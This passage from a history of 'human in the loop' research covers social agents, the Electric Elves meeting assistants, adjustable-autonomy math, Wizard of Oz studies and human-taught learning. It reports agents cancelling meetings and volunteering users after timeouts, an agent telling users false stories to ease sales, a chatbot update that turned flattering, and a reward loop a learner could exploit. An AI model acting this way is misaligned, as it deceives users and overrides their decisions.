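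Depth would not remove the ethical problem, since an agent that knows someone well is better able to manipulate them. The organisers of the 2000 symposium listed "exploiting anthropomorphism" as a topic, along with deception and manipulation. Bickmore and Cassell wrote openly that small talk could reduce the distance between agent and user and so help to make a sale. A user who sees Rea as a partner is also its customer, and the two roles conflict when the apartment costs 50% more than the customer can afford.

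The two symposium agents rely on the same human tendency, but they differ in how misleading they are. Kismet feels no irritation when it looks irritated, but a person can correctly learn from the expression that something is moving too fast for the robot. Rea's remark that it was so exhausted at a sponsors' meeting that it began to lose its voice is false, and the user learns nothing from it about what Rea can do.

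In 1997 Dautenhahn also considered the worry that people might become too attached. Children were already caring for software pets that could "die" if neglected, and some people thought the makers were exploiting an instinct to nurture. Adults might also become addicted, or refuse to switch a program off. She replied that for thousands of years people have formed special relationships with objects such as tools, jewellery, puppets, paintings and cars, and that it is natural to do so.

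Her reply is convincing about attachment in general but less so about agents. Unlike a painting, the software pet reacts when its owner stops looking at it, and its designers chose a reaction that would bring the owner back. Moon's computer got people to reveal intimate information and made them more willing to buy by appearing to confide in them, which no piece of jewellery can do. The same worry now applies to companion chatbots built on language models.

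Dautenhahn later moved closer to the critics' views. *Socially Intelligent Agents in Human Primate Culture* (Dautenhahn, 2004) classes these agents as persuasive technology, meant to change people's behaviour, attitudes or beliefs. She also argued that a less realistic agent may be better, and discussed Masahiro Mori's "uncanny valley", the idea that people find robots unsettling when they look almost but not quite human. Users are also less likely to misunderstand what an agent is if it is obviously mechanical.

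### Sengers and the missing story

Phoebe Sengers, a computer scientist who also worked in critical theory, thought most agents failed as partners because people couldn't make sense of what they did from one minute to the next, and that their faces had little to do with it. In *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents*, Sengers (2004) traces the problem to the way engineers built the agents.

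Programmers commonly wrote separate behaviours, such as eating, sleeping and hunting, and had the agent constantly recalculate which was most appropriate. Each behaviour might be convincing, but the agent switched abruptly whenever the result changed, and these jumps became harder to manage as the number of behaviours grew. The roboticist Rodney Brooks considered combining more than a dozen behaviours a challenge for the field.

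An artificial dog might stop eating and abruptly walk to the door because its value for "explore" has just passed its value for "eat". The designer knows this, but a person watching sees only the sudden change and wants to know why the dog lost interest in its food. Sengers drew on the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who held that people explain objects by cause and effect but explain intentional behaviour by fitting it into a story. If the dog's behaviours have no visible connection, the observer can't fit them into a story, and the dog stops seeming alive.

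She called such agents "schizophrenic", a term she acknowledged was loaded. She took the comparison from R. D. Laing and other critics of psychiatry, who argued that doctors made patients incomprehensible by reducing them to lists of symptoms. Their account of schizophrenia is contentious, but her argument about agents requires only that people interpret behaviour in sequence and that designers had been building it in pieces.

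Sengers's remedy was the Expressivator, an agent architecture that provides visible cues to help people connect one behaviour with the next. The dog might lift its head, prick up its ears and look at the door before leaving its bowl. Breazeal and Fitzpatrick used Kismet's gaze in a similar way, but Sengers wanted the whole sequence of behaviour to make sense, not only the current moment.

Dautenhahn largely agreed with Sengers, who contributed to the 1997 symposium and wrote the opening chapter of Dautenhahn's collection *Human Cognition and Social Agent Technology* (2000). But their proposals differ in a way that matters for honesty. Dautenhahn's autobiographic agent has a history of its own, while Sengers asks for behaviour that people can read as a story. An agent could have either without the other. At its most talkative, Rea complained of showing the researchers the same houses again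 and again, which was more or less true, and claimed to have lived in Boston all its life. Both remarks help the user imagine a character, but only the first comes from anything that happened to Rea. Visible cues raise the same difficulty. When the dog looks at the door because it is about to go there, the look helps people predict its movement, but if a designer adds the look purely for charm, people will see a motive that isn't there.

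### Why the partner is missing from the table

None of the ten meanings of "human in the loop" in Anderson and Fort's table describes the human as a social partner. This is surprising, because the exact phrase appears in the titles of Dautenhahn's 1998 article, the 2000 symposium and the 2001 editorial. Anderson and Fort concede that their survey is limited, and a search by hand through old technical reports could easily miss a few titles. They may also have counted such uses under the loosest of their ten meanings, someone involved with a computer system in any way.

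Their division of people into components and overseers probably contributed too. Kismet's visitor would count as a component, since the robot's vision depends on what the visitor does. But a person who chats with Rea is neither a component nor an overseer, and the same is true of the elderly man who teases his robot.

Researchers also moved to other words for the partner. The subtitle of the 2002 book had already dropped "human in the loop". Breazeal (2005), in *Designing Socially Intelligent Robots*, wrote of robots that people would "work with as partners" and teach. Later, academics adopted "human-AI collaboration", and use of that phrase grew dramatically in the five years to 2022, according to *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023). Over these years, "human in the loop" was used less and less to refer to partners, although research on them continued.

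The omitted work includes a precedent for Anderson and Fort's proposal to rate people by how much they take part in making a technology. Dautenhahn's human in the loop was a designer as well as a user. Edmonds went further, with a scheme in which anyone who spent time with a developing agent would help to make it.

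## 2000 to 2005: agents that decide when to ask

From June 2000, members of a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute used Electric Elves, the system the group presented at that year's symposium. Each member had a software assistant that moved their meetings, volunteered them to give talks and ordered their lunch. Unlike Horvitz's LookOut, which offered help to somebody at a screen, the Elves acted for people who might be in a car or in another meeting, so a question could go unanswered while colleagues waited. When to ask, and what to do if nobody replies, are central problems of adjustable autonomy, an agent's ability to change how much it decides alone and how much it hands to a person.

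### Nine assistants called Friday

*Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes a system of about 15 agents. Nine were personal assistants, one for each of nine people, and each was called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. The others did jobs such as tracking flights or matching people to tasks. A Friday tracked its user's location through a calendar, a GPS receiver on a handheld computer, infrared signals inside the building and activity at the keyboard. If the user seemed too far away to reach a meeting in time, Friday sent a message asking whether to cancel it, delay it or let it go ahead without them. It passed the answer to the other Fridays, which told their own users.

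The agents chose speakers for the weekly research meeting by auction. Each bid stated whether the person was capable of giving the talk and whether they were willing. In eight auctions between July and November, the agents chose the speaker six times, once after only four bids had arrived. One winner's bid was "willing but not capable". People made the other two choices, in one case to give the slot to a visitor. The agents also faxed lunch orders to nearby restaurants, so often that the owner of a local Subway talked of having to market to computers.

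### Two decision trees

Friday first learned from its user, much as Maes's agents did, but with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. For example, the first question might be whether the user is in the building, the next might be how many people the meeting involves, and the decision might be "delay by 15 minutes". Friday built two trees from past cases, one to predict what the user would do and one to predict whether the user would want Friday to ask first. To collect the cases, Friday suggested a response to each problem and showed a checkbox where the user could say whether it should ask in similar situations. Maes's users had set numerical thresholds for when an agent should ask, while Friday had to learn this from the cases.

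*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) reports an early trial in which five people used the system for two weeks, and gives results for two of the more experienced users. The first user's Friday agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, and the user gave it full autonomy. The second user tended to respond differently each time, delaying one meeting and cancelling the next. That user's agent kept making errors, and the user gave it no autonomy.

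Both users responded sensibly to what they had seen, but the first had seen very little. An agent that gets a quarter of its decisions wrong has about a 6 percent chance of getting ten in a row right. Its record on ordinary meetings is also weak evidence of how it will handle unusual ones, where a mistake may do the most harm.

### What happened when nobody answered

When the second tree told Friday to ask, Friday waited for a reply indefinitely. Colleagues gathered in a meeting room and wasted their time, because the absent person's Friday was waiting too. The researchers therefore added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday followed the first tree's prediction. They then ran the system around the clock. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, list four failures:

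- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had drawn too general a rule from its examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday reached the time limit without an answer and cancelled the whole group's weekly meeting.
- Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everybody else.
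- Tambe's Friday reached the time limit and volunteered him for a talk he was unwilling to give.

The time limit undermined the second tree. Users wanted Friday to ask about the decisions they didn't trust it to make, but it made those decisions anyway if they didn't answer within five minutes. In Baum and Laux's terms, the limit turned the user from a gate into a switch. Friday had previously needed the user's answer before it could act, but now the user had five minutes to prevent a mistake and might not have seen the message.

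### Planning for silence

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe concluded that an agent should follow a planned sequence of steps, which they called a "transfer-of-control strategy", rather than choose once between asking and acting. In their notation, H means the human is given the decision, A means the agent decides, and D means the agent changes the arrangements to allow more time, for instance by postponing the meeting. The five-minute limit is written H(5)A. Under HDHA, Friday asks the user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, gives the user more time, and decides for itself only if there is still no answer.

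Friday chose its strategy by solving a Markov decision process, which describes a problem mathematically as a set of situations, the actions possible in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and the rewards or penalties along the way. A standard algorithm then finds the action in each situation with the best expected total reward, after penalties, over the current and later steps. For each meeting, Friday distinguished about 2,800 situations, which differed in such things as the time, the user's location and how often the meeting had already moved. The penalties included those for wasting colleagues' time, for each postponement and for interrupting the user with a question, which had a higher penalty on a mobile phone than in a window on the user's screen.

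In one resulting plan, Friday would ask the user five minutes before the meeting, keep waiting at the scheduled start, and postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user was still missing five minutes after that. Friday asked first because wrongly cancelling a meeting now carried a high penalty. One long delay carried a smaller penalty than many short ones, and the researchers ruled out a fourth postponement.

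Scerri and colleagues also calculated the expected value of some simple strategies, using rough estimates of how fast people reply and how much a delay costs:

| | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
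| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only their direction matters, not their size. The last row is more informative. When the user is away from a large meeting, asking is worth no more than deciding at once, because an answer is so unlikely to arrive in time. People took about an hour on average to answer on a handheld computer, compared with five minutes at their desks.

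Some decisions did not need such elaborate planning. The trade-offs in closing a speaker auction hardly varied from week to week, and the researchers found that three lines of code closed it within a few hours of the time the full method chose. In a simulation with randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 percent of cases. Simple strategies did best when waiting did very little harm or a great deal of it.

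### Seven months with the Elves

None of the four failures recurred after the researchers replaced the decision trees. Scerri and colleagues describe the remaining errors as mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. The group sent very few e-mails about late arrivals, because the Fridays passed on the news. Chalupsky and colleagues count 1,128 monitored meetings over the seven months to December 2000. The agents moved 230 of these by themselves, and people moved 55. The 2002 paper reports nearly 700 meetings over the same months, and says that for most users the agents made at least half of the delays. The totals differ, but in both accounts the agents made many of these decisions alone and people still stepped in often.

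This is better evidence than a simulation, since colleagues lost time when a Friday made a mistake. But the users belonged to the group that built the system, so they understood its errors and had reason to tolerate them. There was also no similar group without assistants for comparison.

Users also wanted more say over when Friday acted alone, so the researchers gave them a tool for setting firm limits. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at the time of a meeting and knew they would answer. Ten such rules, collected from all the users, removed 1,180 of 2,760 situations from consideration. Horvitz's method works badly if the designer's estimates of how bad an outcome would be differ from the user's. The rules partly solved this problem by letting users forbid an outcome, such as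 a missed lunch, without having to put a number on it.

The assistants reduced their users' privacy. A web page showed where everyone was, which saved colleagues from having to look for them, but users disliked having their location continually on display. They also worried about the credit card numbers that the agents used to order lunch. Some began arriving a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Dautenhahn had feared that people would adapt to agents in this way, although punctuality is a fairly harmless example. The system could also have made people less punctual, since anyone running late no longer had to write and apologise.

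### How long to wait

The Elves' model leads to a simple rule for how long an agent should wait. Suppose the person's decision is worth *h*, the agent's own is worth *a*, and waiting for *t* minutes costs *W*(*t*). The person replies at a constant rate *r*, so the probability that no reply has come by time *T* is *e*^(−*rT*). If the agent asks at time 0 and decides for itself at *T*, the expected value is:

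*V*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *r* *e*^(−*rt*) [*h* − *W*(*t*)] *dt* + *e*^(−*rT*) [*a* − *W*(*T*)]

The first term covers a reply at some moment before *T*, and the second covers no reply. Differentiating with respect to *T* shows what a little more waiting adds:

*V*′(*T*) = *e*^(−*rT*) [*r*(*h* − *a*) − *W*′(*T*)]

The agent should therefore keep waiting as long as

*r*(*h* − *a*) > *W*′(*T*)

The left side is the chance of a reply in the next minute multiplied by the advantage of the person's decision. The right side is the loss from waiting that minute.

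For example, a person takes ten minutes to reply on average, a rate of 0.1 replies per minute. The person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6, and waiting *t* minutes reduces the value of either by 0.02*t*². Until the person replies, the expected gain from waiting is 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.4 per minute. The loss from waiting grows by 0.04*t* per minute, which reaches 0.4 after 10 minutes, so the agent should stop waiting then. The probability that the person replies within those 10 minutes is 63 percent.

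In this example, deciding at once is worth 6, and waiting up to 10 minutes is worth about 7.5. Waiting indefinitely is also worth 6, so an agent that never stops waiting loses the whole benefit of asking. If interrupting the user with a phone call reduces the value by 2, the agent shouldn't ask at all, because the reduction is larger than the gain of 1.5.

How long an agent should wait depends heavily on the reply rate. With the average reply times that the researchers estimated for the Elves, and all other values unchanged, an agent should wait 20 minutes for someone at a desk but less than 2 minutes for someone with a handheld computer. If each minute of waiting costs the same as the last, the two sides of the rule never change, and an agent that is right to ask should wait until it gets a reply. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for costs that don't accelerate.

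The rule assumes that the chance of a reply doesn't depend on how long the person has been silent. In practice, someone who has been silent for 20 minutes may well be away from their phone, so *r* falls and the agent should give up sooner. The value of the person's decision, *h*, is also uncertain. The researchers assumed that any answer a user gave was correct, but someone who glances at a message during another meeting may choose badly. If *h* is lower, the agent should wait less, and if *h* falls below *a*, it should not ask.

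Higher stakes don't always lead to more questions. When the researchers varied how much Friday valued colleagues' time, it asked in the most situations at intermediate values. At low values, a mistake did little harm, so Friday acted alone. At very high values, it couldn't risk waiting for a reply, so it again acted alone, even though its own decisions were poor. An agent can calculate correctly and still leave people out of urgent decisions that they would make better.

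### What a person hands over

The waiting rule treats a decision as belonging wholly to either the person or the agent. Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, of Italy's National Research Council, thought that adjustable autonomy needed a more detailed theory of what one party delegates to another. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, their paper for a 1999 symposium, distinguishes closed from open delegation. In closed delegation, a person specifies the task completely, as in "move my three o'clock meeting to four". In open delegation, the person specifies only a result, such as "make sure I don't miss the meeting", and the agent chooses the means. An instruction can also leave the condition open, as in "delay the meeting if necessary", which lets the agent judge what counts as necessary.

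Open delegation is often unavoidable, because the person doesn't know enough about the circumstances in which the agent will act. But the more the agent works out for itself, the more likely it is to do something the person didn't expect. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe five ways in which an agent can respond to a request. Suppose a user asks an agent to e-mail everyone that the user will be 15 minutes late:

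| Kind of help | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Literal help | Sends the e-mail |
| Overhelp | Sends the e-mail and extends the room booking |
| Critical help | Sends text messages instead, because people have already left their desks |
| Critical overhelp | Sends text messages and extends the room booking |
| Hyper-critical help | Cancels the meeting, because the user has forgotten about a flight |

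All but the first can cause what Falcone and Castelfranchi call a collaborative conflict, in which the agent is trying to help and the person objects. The agent may have disrupted a plan that involves other people, misjudged what its action will achieve, or exceeded its role. Friday's prediction was wrong when it cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, but it may also have exceeded its role. A better decision tree would not have settled whether Friday should cancel the meeting itself, even if Tambe couldn't attend.

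They also separate doing a task from checking that it has succeeded. The person can keep the check, give it to the agent, give it to a third party, or leave it undone. Someone who delegates a task openly and keeps the check is still on the loop, but someone who hands over the check as well may learn of a mistake only from an angry colleague. The first user in the early trial granted "full autonomy", which doesn't specify who, if anyone, checks the result.

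In *The human in the loop of a delegated agent* (2001), Falcone and Castelfranchi name four things that determine an agent's autonomy: how open the delegation is, whether the agent may reopen negotiation, how and how much the person controls it, and how strong the delegation is. The human in the loop here is the person who delegates. That person may trust an agent in some respects but not others, for example to know where the user is but not to judge which meetings matter. The agent can also adjust its own autonomy by doing less than asked when it lacks the competence.

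This part of the theory requires an agent to assess its own limits. Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, designed an experiment around a robot that learns how much to rely on its model of the user. They aimed to keep users satisfied even as the robot became worse at interpreting them.

### One person and several robots

A robot that needs help faces much the same problem as Friday, but it may be the only one that can see what has gone wrong. Jean Scholtz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology noted that robotics experts had built most robot interfaces for other robotics experts. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, wanted designs that could "accommodate the human in-the-loop", including people who knew the job but not the robot. Scholtz first distinguished supervisors,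 operators and peers, then divided the last two to make five roles:

- A *supervisor* oversees several robots. When one gets into difficulty, the supervisor helps it or assigns an operator.
- An *operator* works "inside" a robot, by choosing points for it to drive through, steering it by hand or changing its program.
- A *mechanic* deals with the robot's physical parts.
- A *teammate* works alongside the robot towards a shared goal.
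- A *bystander* happens to be in the same place, and may have no training.

The list of roles combines the supervisors and operators studied in automation research with the partners studied in research on social agents. Each role needs different information. For example, a supervisor of six robots needs to know which one is stuck, while a bystander in a corridor needs to know which way a robot is about to turn. Scholtz therefore proposed evaluating interfaces by the situation awareness they give people.

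How many robots one supervisor can manage depends on how long each can do without attention. In 2001, Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and two colleagues measured how a robot's performance changed when its operator neglected it. They compared four designs, from steering by hand to full autonomy. The more autonomous the design, the longer the operator could neglect the robot without a serious loss of performance. But hand steering gave the robot more detailed guidance, so a more autonomous design could perform worse than hand steering when the operator gave the robot full attention.

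Olsen and Goodrich called the number of robots that one person can run at once "fan-out". If a robot performs acceptably for a time *N* without attention, and then needs the person for a time *I*, the formula is:

fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I* = 1 + *N*/*I*

If a robot can search a building alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of instructions, the fan-out is 1 + 4/1 = 5. After instructing the first robot, the operator has 4 minutes to instruct the other four and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

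This is an upper limit, because real robots don't need help at such regular intervals. If both times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation (with exponentially distributed times) gives an average of 3.2 working robots, compared with 4 under the regular schedule. A robot that needs help waits an average of over a minute for the operator. Switching between robots adds further delay. If the operator needs half a minute to work out where each robot is and what it was doing, *I* rises to 1.5 minutes and the fan-out falls to about 3.7, or three robots in practice.

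*N* and *I* are also hard to fix in advance. A robot that can run unattended for 4 minutes in an empty corridor may manage only 30 seconds among rubble. If one robot has to open a door before the others can pass, neglecting it stops them all. An operator who runs as many robots as the formula allows has no spare time for an emergency. Fan-out measures whether the operator has enough time, but not whether they would notice a robot searching the wrong floor without reporting a problem.

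The same competition for attention affects the waiting rule. Scerri and colleagues treated each of Friday's decisions separately, though they acknowledged that a person given many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. Suppose five agents, with the values in the earlier example, question the same person at once. If the person still answers one request every ten minutes, the reply rate for each agent drops from 0.1 to 0.02 per minute. Under the rule, each agent should wait 2 minutes instead of 10, and its chance of an answer in that time falls from 63 percent to 4 percent. The agents would therefore make nearly all the decisions themselves when the person had the most decisions to make. Present-day AI agents raise the same problem when they send one person a stream of permission requests.

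## The person as hidden operator, teacher and paid worker

When nobody answered, Friday could make the decision itself. Other systems can't, because the part that would decide doesn't work yet, so a person has to do it. Sometimes that person secretly operates the system, sometimes they teach it until it can decide alone, and sometimes a company pays them a few cents for each answer.

### The experimenter behind the curtain

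In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person produces behaviour that the user takes to be the machine's. J. F. Kelley, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, coined the name around 1980, after the fake wizard in L. Frank Baum's novel. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls that a real curtain hid him from his participants and that others in his laboratory had already run "experimenter in the loop" studies.

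*An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984) describes how Kelley built CAL, a calendar program that would accept typed English. At first CAL couldn't process language at all, and Kelley simulated the whole system himself. He used the messages people typed to write a first version. Then 15 people tried it, and he stepped in whenever it failed and extended its dictionary after each session. He had less and less to do, until he could leave the loop.

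Six new people then used CAL without his help and stored 87 appointments. Three were wrong and never corrected, which gives a success rate of 97 percent. The rate falls to 86 percent if the successes also exclude two mistakes that the user corrected, two appointments that CAL gave up on and five that it got right only after asking a question.

Good and colleagues (1984) used the method at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, to build a "user-derived interface" for e-mail. They gave 67 people who had never used e-mail a list of tasks, such as getting rid of any memo about morale, but no manual or menus. When the software didn't recognise a command, it alerted a hidden operator, who could see a copy of the user's screen. If the command seemed simple enough for software to handle, the operator typed an equivalent command that the software understood, and the user saw only the result.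 Otherwise, the operator sent an error message.

The researchers kept changing the software to fit what people typed. The first version could handle 7 percent of the 1,070 commands people came up with during the study, and the final version could handle 76 percent. The most useful change, which a third of the commands needed, was to accept the three most common synonyms for each term. The designers' original command names, based on existing e-mail systems, matched people's choice of verb only 26 percent of the time.

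The 76 percent includes commands that the researchers used to improve the software. A fairer test is how each version did with the people who used it, and by that measure the average rose from 3 to 80 percent. This result also depends on the task and the equipment. Two-thirds of the verbs people used for deleting a message were "delete", and the keyboard had a key with that label.

### Hidden operators of robots

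Researchers on social robots took up the method partly to study how people would respond to abilities that nobody had built yet. Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction (HRI) from 2001 to 2011:

| What the researchers did or reported | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Used the operator for speech and language | 72.2% |
| Used the operator for non-verbal behaviour | 48.1% |
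| Limited what the operator could make the robot do | 90.7% |
| Limited what the operator could recognise | 11% |
| Used the method in repeated rounds of design | 24.1% |
| Trained the operator beforehand | 5.4% |
| Measured the operator's mistakes | 3.7% |

The gap between the third and fourth rows weakens many claims about social robots. Suppose a robot in a care home can say only 20 sentences. The operator hears a resident mumble a joke, notices that she is tired and picks the right sentence. A machine could say that sentence, but the operator used human understanding to choose it. The experiment may show that residents like a robot that always picks the right sentence, but it can't show that such a robot is possible to build.

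Small differences in understanding add up over a conversation. An operator who chooses well 99 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of giving 20 good replies in a row (0.99²⁰), while a program that chooses well 80 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance. Since only two of the 54 experiments reported measuring the operator's mistakes, readers usually can't tell how well a program would have to perform to get the same results.

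The operator's equipment, which users can't see, also affects their opinion of the robot. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026), five novice operators talked with 25 people through the same robotic head, using three interfaces. With the most limited one, the operator saw video and a transcript and pressed buttons to trigger prepared remarks. The second added live sound. The third was a virtual-reality headset that passed the operator's own voice, gaze and facial expressions to the robot. Users preferred the robot when its operator wore the headset, and the most limited interface produced the longest silences. The headset changed several things at once, including the voice, so the experiment doesn't show which of them people liked.

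Other researchers in the room can also make a robot look more capable. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020) analysed recordings of their own study of a "voice-controlled" vacuum cleaner. The operator sat in plain view with a laptop, posing as an observer. A colleague introduced each task from a script that the operator was also following, and told participants what to call the robot. The two had to coordinate and repair breakdowns without revealing that the operator was controlling the robot.

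More recent robots often run without an operator, but not all of them can hold a conversation. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a 2025 review of 70 studies from 2019 to mid-2023, classifies 68.6 percent of the robots as fully autonomous, although its search terms favoured such robots. The review counts a robot that follows a fixed script as autonomous. In 43 percent of the studies where the robot spoke or made sounds, it didn't use audio input. When researchers did operate a robot, they typically didn't tell its users.

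Kelley aimed to remove the operator by the end of the work. Thill (2026), in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, argues that robot researchers have largely lost sight of this aim, and that hidden operators let them test imagined scenarios without building the abilities those scenarios need. Riek found that fewer than a quarter of the experiments used repeated rounds of design, which supports the complaint. Thill accepts that the method has legitimate uses. Simulating a robot is a cheap way to find out whether people want it before building it.

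*Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) describes a method that Mavrikis and Gutierrez-Santos used in 2010 to develop teaching software. A human tutor starts by talking freely with a student and watching the student's face. In each round, the researchers remove some of the tutor's ways of communicating and some of the freedom to improvise, until the tutor can do little more than software could. If students still learn at that point, the result is evidence about the software as well as the tutor. Researchers can also simulate the user instead of the machine, as *The Oz of Wizard*, by Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati, proposed for testing robots.

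### Teaching with a paintbrush

A teacher also supplies what the machine lacks, but does so openly and leaves something behind. In 2003 Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen described Crayons, a tool for people who wanted a camera to recognise something, such as a hand, but knew nothing about image processing. It worked in a loop:

1. The user paints over a few patches of a picture, with one colour for "hand" and another for "background".
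2. Crayons trains a classifier, a program that sorts each pixel into one of the two groups.
3. Crayons displays the result on top of the picture.
4. The user paints over the mistakes, and Crayons trains the classifier again.

Fails and Olsen called this interactive machine learning. Usually, a specialist chose which image features the program would use, then let it train for as long as it needed. Crayons had to select the features automatically and finish training within seconds, or the user would lose track of what they were doing. Fails and Olsen therefore used decision trees, which train quickly.

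This role suits people well, because anyone can see that the program has mistaken a table for a hand. But users see only the pictures on the screen, so if they stop when those look right, the classifier may still fail in different light or on darker skin.

### Teaching with praise

Some tasks are hard to paint or demonstrate but easy to judge. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number as a reward after each, and learns which actions lead to the highest total. Standard algorithms assume that a reward evaluates what has just happened and that the same behaviour always earns the same reward, but both assumptions may fail when a person gives the rewards by pressing a button.

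In 2006 Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The teachers used a mouse to give rewards between −1 and 1, and could attach a reward to a particular object. Thomaz and Breazeal told them to use object rewards as feedback on what Sophie had done with the object, but many people instead rewarded objects that they wanted Sophie to use next. If a teacher clicks on the bowl to mean "pick this up", the algorithm applies the reward to Sophie's last action, which may have been putting down the flour.

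About 70 percent of the rewards were positive, even though a robot that is still learning makes many mistakes. Too much positive reward can stop the robot from finishing its task. Suppose baking a cake takes ten steps, each earning 1 point, and the lesson then ends. If the teacher gives 1 point for a step forward but takes away only half a point for a step back, the robot gains half a point each time it goes back and forth. After 20 rounds it has the same 10 points it would get for the cake, and it can keep going, so an algorithm that maximises total reward will learn never to finish the cake.

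Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving teachers a separate way to point out what the robot, Sophie, should do next. They also had Sophie look at the objects it was considering before it acted, so that teachers knew when a hint would help. People then taught Sophie in fewer attempts and with fewer failures.

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone changed the algorithm in their 2009 TAMER framework, which learns to predict *H*(*s*, *a*), the approval a trainer would give to action *a* in situation *s*, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future approval, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered the consequences. The cake robot would go forward, because it would predict 1 point for a step forward and minus half a point for a step back.

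TAMER also allows for the trainer's reaction time. If *f* is the probability distribution of that delay, an action that began *b* seconds before the button press and ended *e* seconds before it receives this share of the credit:

share = ∫ₑᵇ *f*(*x*) *dx*

Suppose a trainer takes between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely, and the program starts a new action every 0.4 seconds. If the trainer presses the button just as an action ends, that action gets a third of the credit and the one before it gets two-thirds.

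In Knox and Stone's tests, people trained TAMER to clear about 65 lines of the video game Tetris by its third game. Most of the automatic methods in the comparison had learned almost nothing by then, but the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. A trainer's approval quickly teaches a program roughly what the trainer knows, but is a poor way to improve it beyond that.

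In 2017, James MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback depends on the learner's recent behavior, so the same action may earn less praise once the learner does it routinely. TAMER could wrongly treat this drop as a change in the person's opinion of the action.

### People are not oracles

Another way to save a teacher's time is active learning, in which the program chooses the examples. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic cycle, in which the researcher selects examples that the model can't recognise, a person labels them, and the model trains on the new labels. Theorists call this person an "oracle" and assume that they answer every question correctly and are always willing to be asked.

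In 2014 Saleema Amershi, Maya Cakmak, Knox and Todd Kulesza collected case studies of real people in this role. People found constant questions annoying and could lose track of what the system had already learned. They wanted to explain and demonstrate as well as label. They also changed their minds about what they were teaching. In an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, experts sorted the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave a page the same label only about four-fifths of the time. Someone sorting pages about travel may not decide whether an airport car park counts until they see a page about one.

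The case studies don't establish how much harm each of these problems does in a typical system. But they show that it is unsafe to choose a learning method by its performance with simulated teachers, as Maes and Kozierok did with their meeting agents. Amershi and her co-authors recommended studying users while designing the algorithm.

Millions of people have since taught chatbots in this way, many without knowing it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said this was partly because it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A user who clicks thumbs-up may mean "thank you" or "I agree", but training treats the click as a judgement of quality.

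### A crowd inside the word processor

Volunteers and users don't supply enough answers for every purpose, so researchers began to treat human effort as something a program could call on when needed. Luis von Ahn called this human computation. In his ESP Game, developed with Laura Dabbish and published in 2004, two strangers saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word. That word then became a label for the picture. A year later Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for small payments. Its name comes from an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside.

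Soylent, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented in 2010, put such workers inside Microsoft Word. A writer could select a paragraph and ask for a shorter version. Bernstein and his colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of the answers to open-ended tasks like this were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, and others rewrote things that nobody had asked them to touch. Soylent therefore split the job into three steps:

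- *Find*: about ten workers mark passages that could be shorter, and Soylent keeps those that at least a fifth of them have marked.
- *Fix*: a few other workers each rewrite one of these passages.
- *Verify*: a third group votes out rewrites that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

The method cut texts to about 85 percent of their original length. In a similar test of proofreading, workers caught about two-thirds of the errors. No single worker has much control over the text, so careless work does less damage. But a worker who sees only one passage may not notice that a cut has removed something the next page depends on.

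Voting helps because several moderately reliable people can be more reliable together. If three workers are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with this probability:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

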